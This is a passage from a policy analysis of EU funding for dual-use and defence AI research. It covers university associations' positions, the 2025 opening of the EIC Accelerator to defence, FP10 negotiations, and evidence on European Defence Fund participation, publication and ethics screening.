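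CESAER's main argument is that civil research does best when people, materials and ideas move freely, while work close to military use needs restrictions. Nearly all advanced technology could have some military use. If the EU put all of it into one dual-use category, civil projects would face security rules they don't need. But if it ignored the risks, universities could break export control law. CESAER therefore rejects new labels such as Taylor's "dual-use by default".

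CESAER proposes a scale of "defence proximity". At the low end, researchers would work openly in FP10. As the work got closer to military use, restrictions would increase and the project would move to the EDF's successor. For example, a team might use public photographs to develop and publish a method for learning from few images, then transfer to the defence fund when it wants to train the system on an army's drone footage. CESAER distinguishes this scale from the usual measure of a technology's maturity, because a finished product can have nothing to do with defence. It also asks the Commission to state in each call, where possible, whether export controls are likely to apply.

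The scale is still only a sketch, and CESAER doesn't say how many steps it has. Most universities that use something similar keep their methods internal. Moving a project would depend on expert judgement, and a team that likes its open grant has a reason to delay the move.

LERU, the League of European Research Universities, has similar worries. Its *Defence Research in European Universities* separates three meanings of dual use: research that export law controls, research that defence planners consider important, and research that might find a military use one day. Most of the trouble arises with the second, where the law gives universities little guidance. A lot of AI research probably belongs there. In May 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026), LERU asked that mainly military research stay in dedicated funds such as the EDF. It also wanted Britain and Switzerland to remain in FP10,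 and researchers to be free from pressure to advertise military applications to win grants.

Neither side offers much evidence. Taylor names no project that the civil-only rule has blocked, and CESAER relies on its members' experience to claim that merging civil and military research would slow both. For AI, though, CESAER has the better argument. Military projects can already use general methods developed in civil ones, and a team that needs soldiers or military data can apply to the EDF. Ending the rule would mainly help projects that combine civil and military aims.

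Separate funds also help academics who refuse military work. A professor in Bremen can currently apply to Horizon Europe without checking whether the project has a military purpose. If the programme became dual-use by default, she would have to check each call for one.

### From the white paper to the first exception

The Commission opened this debate in January 2024 with a white paper that offered three options: make better use of the links between existing civil and military programmes, drop the civil-only rule in FP10, or create a new fund for dual-use technology. Universities and academic institutions largely rejected the idea of dual-use projects in FP10, Science|Business reported.

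LERU preferred the first option, partly because it would leave room for universities with ethical objections to military research. The European University Association (EUA) was less sure. It feared that calls for dual-use research would shut out partners from outside the EU, and it was concerned that the effect of such work on researchers' careers was unknown. But it also saw a risk in keeping FP10 civil, since governments might then move money from it to the EDF.

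In 2025 the Commission nevertheless proposed to open part of Horizon Europe, the current programme, to defence. That part, the European Innovation Council (EIC), helps companies bring new technology to market. LERU's secretary-general, Kurt Deketelaere, protested that the Commission had acted "overnight and without any new stakeholder consultation", according to Times Higher Education's *Alarm over EU plan to use Horizon funding for defence*. He said that Horizon Europe and its predecessors had been exclusively civil for over 40 years and that the decision would further damage academics' trust in the Commission.

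The European Parliament and the Council of the EU approved the change in December 2025 through *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653*, which came into force on 23 December. According to its preamble, defence start-ups struggle to find investors, and the EDF cannot buy shares in them directly. The preamble describes the change as a "targeted exception" for the current budget period, so the rules from 2028 remain open.

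The exception covers only the EIC Accelerator, the part of the EIC that supports individual companies:

| Part of Horizon Europe | Who can receive the money | What a project may aim at |
|---|---|---|
| EIC Accelerator, ordinary support | Start-ups and small companies, exceptionally slightly larger ones | A civil use, with possible military uses as well |
| EIC Accelerator, scale-up scheme for strategic technologies | The same kinds of company | Defence technology too |
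| Everything else, including European Research Council grants and joint research projects | Universities, institutes and companies | Civil uses only |

A university therefore still cannot use a Horizon Europe grant for military research, and the exception gives it no new money of its own. However, a professor who founds a company can benefit if the company qualifies.

The regulation also partly confirms the EUA's fear about foreign partners. The Commission may now limit dual-use projects in the Accelerator to companies from EU countries, or from EU countries and selected partner countries. In the defence scheme, companies must be in the EU, Ukraine, or a non-EU country in the European Economic Area that belongs to Horizon Europe, such as Norway, which excludes British and Swiss companies. These limits don't affect academic projects yet, but similar ones in FP10's joint research would affect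 many.

The same law lets the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for computing infrastructure and digital skills, support dual-use projects. AI researchers may notice this change more. The programme can also fund AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training AI models. According to the preamble, the defence industry should use these centres too, so a lab with purely civil grants could share a computer with military projects.

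The EIC launched its €100 million defence scheme on 17 June 2026, EUbusiness reported in *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026). The scheme buys shares in defence start-ups for between €10 million and €30 million each, according to Science|Business, so it can fund ten companies at most and perhaps only three or four. That is tiny beside the rest of Horizon Europe, but the universities are worried about the precedent it sets.

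### FP10 and the European Competitiveness Fund in December 2026

The larger decision is about funding for 2028 to 2034. In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for FP10, which will keep the name Horizon Europe, and left out the civil-only rule. The EUA complained that this made the status of dual-use research ambiguous, according to Agence Europe's *European university associations fear for funding of basic research*. Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual use projects in Horizon Europe* reports that research ministers mostly supported dual-use projects that September but wanted safeguards. Slovakia's Ján Hrinko, for instance, asked for better protection of research data and firm ethical guidelines.

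National governments agreed on most of their position in June 2026, but left the total budget open. The Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) makes "dual-use by design" a general principle of the programme and lets the EIC support defence technology up to a capped share of the innovation budget. EUA (2026) objects that dual-use projects could then appear anywhere in FP10, including its basic research grants, and would prefer to confine them to clearly marked calls with strong safeguards. It also opposes EIC funding for purely defence projects, even with a cap. The Council's text permits dual-use work without requiring it, so a purely civil proposal could still win. It is harder to predict whether reviewers would come to favour proposals with a military use, as LERU fears.

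The European Parliament's research committee adopted its position on 10 November by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. It wants to raise the Horizon budget to €200 billion and have at least 30 independent experts advise on priorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). The full Parliament still had to approve the position as its mandate for talks with the governments.

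The European Competitiveness Fund, which would merge 14 existing programmes, is at much the same stage. The Commission proposed €234.3 billion for it. (Taylor's figure of €410 billion seems to include FP10's €175 billion.) ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on position on European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026) explains that governments agreed a partial position in June, again without settling the budget. The same parliamentary committee voted on 10 November for €264.35 billion and a specific programme for defence research, development and innovation. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026) lists the programme's three parts: early research, finance for defence start-ups, and joint applied research tied to military priorities. The first and third would suit universities and institutes best. The programme is also close to the protected budget that Taylor and the institutes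 want.

Parliament was due to deal with the committee's mandate for the fund at its session of 23 to 26 November. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026) lists a debate on the EU's long-term budget among the highlights but no vote on the fund. Parliament may still have approved the mandate, because it can do so without a vote if nobody objects.

Neither law can be finished until governments agree on the long-term budget, and defence research could lose money in those talks. Taylor recalls that in the last budget round, the Commission proposed €11.45 billion for the EDF and governments cut it by 39%, to €7.01 billion.

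## What the evidence shows about the fund's effect on AI research

Some of the disagreement about the fund is over factual questions, including whether it draws researchers into military work, how much they can publish, whether the ethics checks protect anyone, and whether civil AI research differs from military AI research at all. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) has the most evidence on the fund as a whole. It covers the three years to July 2024 and includes some later figures. The Commission was judging its own programme, and much of the praise comes from organisations that had received grants, so the counts and budget figures are more useful than the opinions.

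### First-time participants and new money

In the first three calls, 1,065 organisations that had never taken part in the fund or its two smaller predecessors won places in EDF projects (504, 275 and 286 in each call). The three calls had 1,366 different participants, so nearly four in five were new, if the Commission counted both groups in the same way.

These organisations were new to EU defence programmes but may have been doing military work for years, so the figures don't necessarily show a large movement into military research. An arms maker that had ignored the earlier programmes counts as a newcomer, as does a university whose engineers have long worked for their own defence ministry. The figures also cover organisations of every kind (small firms make up 43% of all participants), and a university with one professor in one project counts the same as a university with dozens of people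 in several.

In 2022, 576 organisations applied to the fund for the first time, and another 693 did in 2023. In each year, that was more than twice the number of newcomers that won places. Failed proposals also take up researchers' time, so the fund probably has some effect on researchers it never funds.

Small firms and research organisations submitted 28% more proposals in 2024 than in 2023. This was only slightly more than the 25% rise in proposals of all kinds, according to the European Commission's summary report on the same evaluation. The 28% figure also doesn't separate universities from small firms such as drone start-ups.

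The European Commission estimates that joint European spending on defence research rose from about €250 million in 2022 to €580 million in 2025. The EDF supplied €300 million of the 2025 total, and all other joint projects supplied €280 million. Nearly all the growth therefore came from the fund, and governments don't seem to have cut their other joint projects to make room for it. These figures cover all defence technologies, so they can't show whether AI researchers left civil work to do the extra research.

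The fund's pull may be strongest in countries that spend little on military research. In its first year, the EDF gave organisations in each of 15 countries, including Greece, Spain and Ireland, roughly as much as the country's entire defence research and development budget, and in some cases far more. CERTH, which coordinated FaRADAI, is Greek, and two of the three civilian universities that lead projects from the 2024 round are in Greece and Spain. These cases are too few to prove that the pull is stronger there, but a Greek computer scientist who wants military funding presumably has fewer choices at home than a French one.

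Only a small part of the fund is explicitly for AI. Digital transformation, the closest budget category, received €203.7 million of the €5.36 billion planned for 2021 to 2025, or 3.8%. AI projects also get money under other headings. In the European Commission's list of projects from the 2021 round, KOIOS and FaRADAI come under digital transformation, but AInception, which uses AI for cyber defence, comes under cyber. Shephard Media's *European Commission allocates over €25.5 million to AI projects* lists four AI projects from that round, which together received €25.57 million: KOIOS, AInception, one on satellite images and one on language. Adding FaRADAI's €18.5 million gives about €44 million, a little under 4% of the €1.2 billion that UniBg gives for the round. The true share is higher, since projects on drones or cockpits may also include AI.

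Judging whether the fund draws academics away from civil AI requires knowing how much of its money reaches universities and how much civil EU money for AI the same groups could have had instead. The Commission's breakdown by company size doesn't show the universities' share. Small firms received about 20% of the funding and somewhat larger ones about 6%, which leaves 74% for big arms makers, research institutes, universities and everyone else.

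The fund brings organisations into EU military research and pays for a lot of joint work that governments weren't paying for before. These figures don't show whether it has moved a noticeable share of Europe's AI researchers out of civil work. Grants the size of Bergamo's probably have little direct effect on a department. Money may not be the main attraction, since small firms and research organisations told the Commission that they applied mainly to work with partners in other countries.

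The effect on careers is harder to measure, and the EUA has raised it as an open question. A count of organisations can't show whether doctoral students who worked on EDF projects later found it easy to get civilian posts, which depends a lot on what they were able to publish.

### What researchers can publish

At least one KOIOS researcher has published an ordinary machine learning paper with public code, so Taylor's report that smaller participants can publish little of what they find can't be true of all the AI work. *Probabilistic Integral Circuits* (Gala, de Campos and colleagues, 2024) presents a new kind of model for estimating how probable a piece of data is. It was published at AISTATS, an international conference on AI and statistics. Cassio de Campos of Eindhoven, one of the five authors, thanks KOIOS for its support.

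The paper starts from probabilistic circuits, which compute probabilities through a network of additions and multiplications. These circuits give exact answers quickly, but the hidden factors they use to explain the data can take only a limited set of separate values. Models with continuously varying hidden factors often fit the data better, but using one requires computing the integral ∫ p(z) p(x | z) dz, where x is the data and z is the hidden factor. A computer usually can't do this exactly.

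Gala and colleagues add integrals to the circuits as a new kind of unit. They then approximate each integral with a weighted sum, Σ wₙ p(zₙ) p(x | zₙ), over a fixed set of points zₙ, which becomes more accurate with more points. The result is an ordinary circuit that is fast to use, with small neural networks supplying the numbers inside it.

The paper measures how many bits per pixel each model needs to encode images outside its training data, where fewer is better. The new model needed 1.18 bits on handwritten digits, against 1.21 for a standard circuit with the same structure, and 3.27 against 3.34 on pictures of clothing. A rival method that searches for a better structure needed only 1.14 on the digits and matched the new model on the clothing. On English text, the new model needed 1.22 bits per character, against 1.35 for the next best model compared. These are solid, modest improvements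 in a specialised area, and nothing in the paper is military.

One co-author of a KOIOS-funded paper works in Edinburgh and had a British grant, so the funding did not prevent an open collaboration with someone outside the EU.

FaRADAI has paid for an open-access book chapter that reviews the standard ways of coping with scarce military data but contains no experiments of its own. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, KOIOS planned to share learning resources so that others could reproduce its tests. It is unclear whether "others" included anyone outside the consortium.

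Taylor's report and these publications are compatible. A university group can develop a general method, test it on public data and publish it, while the company that applies the method to infrared images of vehicles may have to keep its results secret. This suits academics quite well, since conference papers help them get their next job and classified reports mostly don't. But readers learn only how well the method performs on handwritten digits, and can't check whether it works on the military problem that the grant was for.

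A few publications can't show what share of the fund's results stays secret. Nobody can count the papers that consortia decided not to write, and others may still appear, because papers often come out after a grant ends. The Commission has also had trouble finding out what its projects produce. When it asked grant holders about patents, none answered that question.

### How the ethics checks work

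The Commission checks proposals for ethical problems in four steps:

1. The consortium assesses its own proposal and declares any ethical issues.
2. The Commission's project officers look through the proposal for issues themselves, which the Commission calls pre-screening.
3. If either the consortium or the officers have found an issue, the proposal goes to ethics screening. The Commission does this only for proposals that have already won a place on the funding list or the reserve list.
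4. If the issues are serious or complex, the proposal goes on to a full ethics assessment.

Under Article 7 of the fund's regulation, independent experts help screen and assess proposals for ethical issues. The Commission can write conditions into the grant agreement and must reject ethically unacceptable proposals.

By 31 July 2024 the Commission had screened 142 proposals and fully assessed six of them (about 4%). It had selected 162 projects by then, so at least 20 had not been screened. Some may not have been screened because nobody had found an issue, and others, from the 2023 round, may still have been waiting.

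The count of six is not evidence that the checks are lax or that the projects are mostly harmless. The Commission would report the same two figures if six of the 142 proposals had serious problems and the screeners found them all, or if 30 had serious problems and the screeners missed 24.

The evaluation's monitoring table gives only the two counts. It would be more informative if it also showed how many proposals the Commission rejected, how many it changed, and what conditions it set. An even better test would be to have outside experts review a random sample of the proposals that passed, without knowing the original verdict, and see how often they disagreed. Brunet has called for a similar check, in which independent civilian experts would examine the fund's AI projects.

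The second step partly addresses his complaint that reviewers depend on what applicants say about themselves, because a project officer can raise an issue that the consortium left out. But the officer works for the Commission, which wants the fund to succeed, and she may know far less than the applicants about what a given algorithm can do. She is also reviewing a plan, and a consortium that promises "decision support" may not yet know how much soldiers will rely on the finished system under pressure.

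In principle, the checks on EDF proposals protect a researcher who fears working on an illegal weapon or a system outside human control. They don't help someone who objects to military work as such, because every EDF project has a military purpose and the Commission can't treat that purpose as an ethical problem. The checks also apply to whole proposals, so a junior researcher can't use them to opt out of one task in a project that has passed.

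### One image classifier, sorted three ways

Many people say that AI methods are neither civil nor military, as Theobald said of thermal cameras in Kassel. An image classifier that learns from few examples is a good test of this claim, because FaRADAI and KOIOS set out to improve such classifiers and a close civil counterpart exists.

*Are Sparse Neural Networks Better Hard Sample Learners?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neural networks in which most of the connections are missing. Such networks need less computing power. The Dutch Research Council partly funded the work through a programme on managing the electricity grid. Co-author Mykola Pechenizkiy also leads the KOIOS team at Eindhoven University of Technology.

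In one experiment, researchers trained an ordinary network on small photographs in 100 categories, such as apples and buses. They scored each photograph by how far the network's prediction was from the right answer, then trained new networks from scratch on only the highest-scoring photographs. When they used the hardest 30%, networks thinned out by two of the five methods clearly beat the full network, especially when few connections remained. This is probably because a full network memorises the quirks of a small data set.

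In another experiment, the authors altered the training photographs slightly, in ways designed to mislead a network. Most of the networks with 90% of their connections removed were about as accurate as the full network on normal photographs, and better at resisting the attacks. (Even 30% of this collection is about 150 photographs per category, far more than soldiers would have of a new enemy vehicle.)

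This work's methods do not distinguish it from a defence project, since its experiments tested frugality and robustness, which were also aims of KOIOS. Its subject matter would not distinguish it either, because Gala and colleagues tested their partly EDF-funded model on digits and clothing. The fund's AI calls are based on the assumption that methods move between civilian and defence research. According to CNIT's *FARADAI*, a project page from one of FaRADAI's Italian members, projects should draw on civilian research and produce benefits beyond defence. People who say that civil and military AI can't be told apart are therefore right about methods.

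An AI model's **likely use** depends mostly on its training data. A classifier trained on images of apples and buses could be used in an electricity substation or on a drone, and its developers can't predict which. Retraining it on infrared images of armoured vehicles makes a military use very likely. The EDF research project STORE works with data that is clearly military. The European Commission's *STORE Factsheet EDF22* (2023) describes a shared European database of labelled defence images for developing and comparing systems that recognise new threats. Indra, the Spanish defence company that coordinated the Spanish members of the FaRADAI project, likewise lists target detection, recognition and tracking among the models' tasks on its page *FaRADAI*.

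The European Commission reports that Ukraine's armed forces already use surveillance and threat recognition software from AI4DEF, a project funded under one of the EDF's predecessors. Most academic work is further from military use, and reasonable people will disagree about how close it should come.

**By stated purpose**, the sorting is much easier:

| Work | Who paid | What the data show | Method | Likely use | Stated purpose |
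|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Dutch Research Council | Everyday objects | General | Open | Civil |
| Gala and colleagues | KOIOS and several civil funders | Digits, clothing, English text | General | Open | Military for the KOIOS share |
| STORE | EDF | Military scenes and equipment | General | Military | Military |

An EDF grant is therefore easier to decide on than a civil grant with possible military uses. A university that wants to refuse military purposes can turn down KOIOS and STORE and accept the electricity grant without having to predict how the research will be used. If it wanted to refuse everything with a possible military use, it would have to give up all three grants and most computer vision research.

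The middle row is awkward, though, because KOIOS was a defence project but supported work on a general model that would fit just as well in a civil one. The grant's military purpose can be hard to see in any one result, and the paper's title and abstract give no sign that a defence fund was involved. Refusing KOIOS therefore looks excessive for a university that objects to harmful results. A university that objects to serving a military programme would still have reason to refuse, because the same consortium was also working on automatic target recognition.

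A project's stated purpose also applies only to the work a researcher agrees to do herself. The EDF runs what the Commission calls "spin-in" calls, which pay consortia to bring technology from civil EU projects, including those in Horizon Europe, into defence. An arms maker may win funding under one of these calls to adapt a method that a computer scientist published under a purely civil grant. If she objects to her work being used in war, turning down EDF money won't prevent it, and the only sure way to do so would be not to publish.
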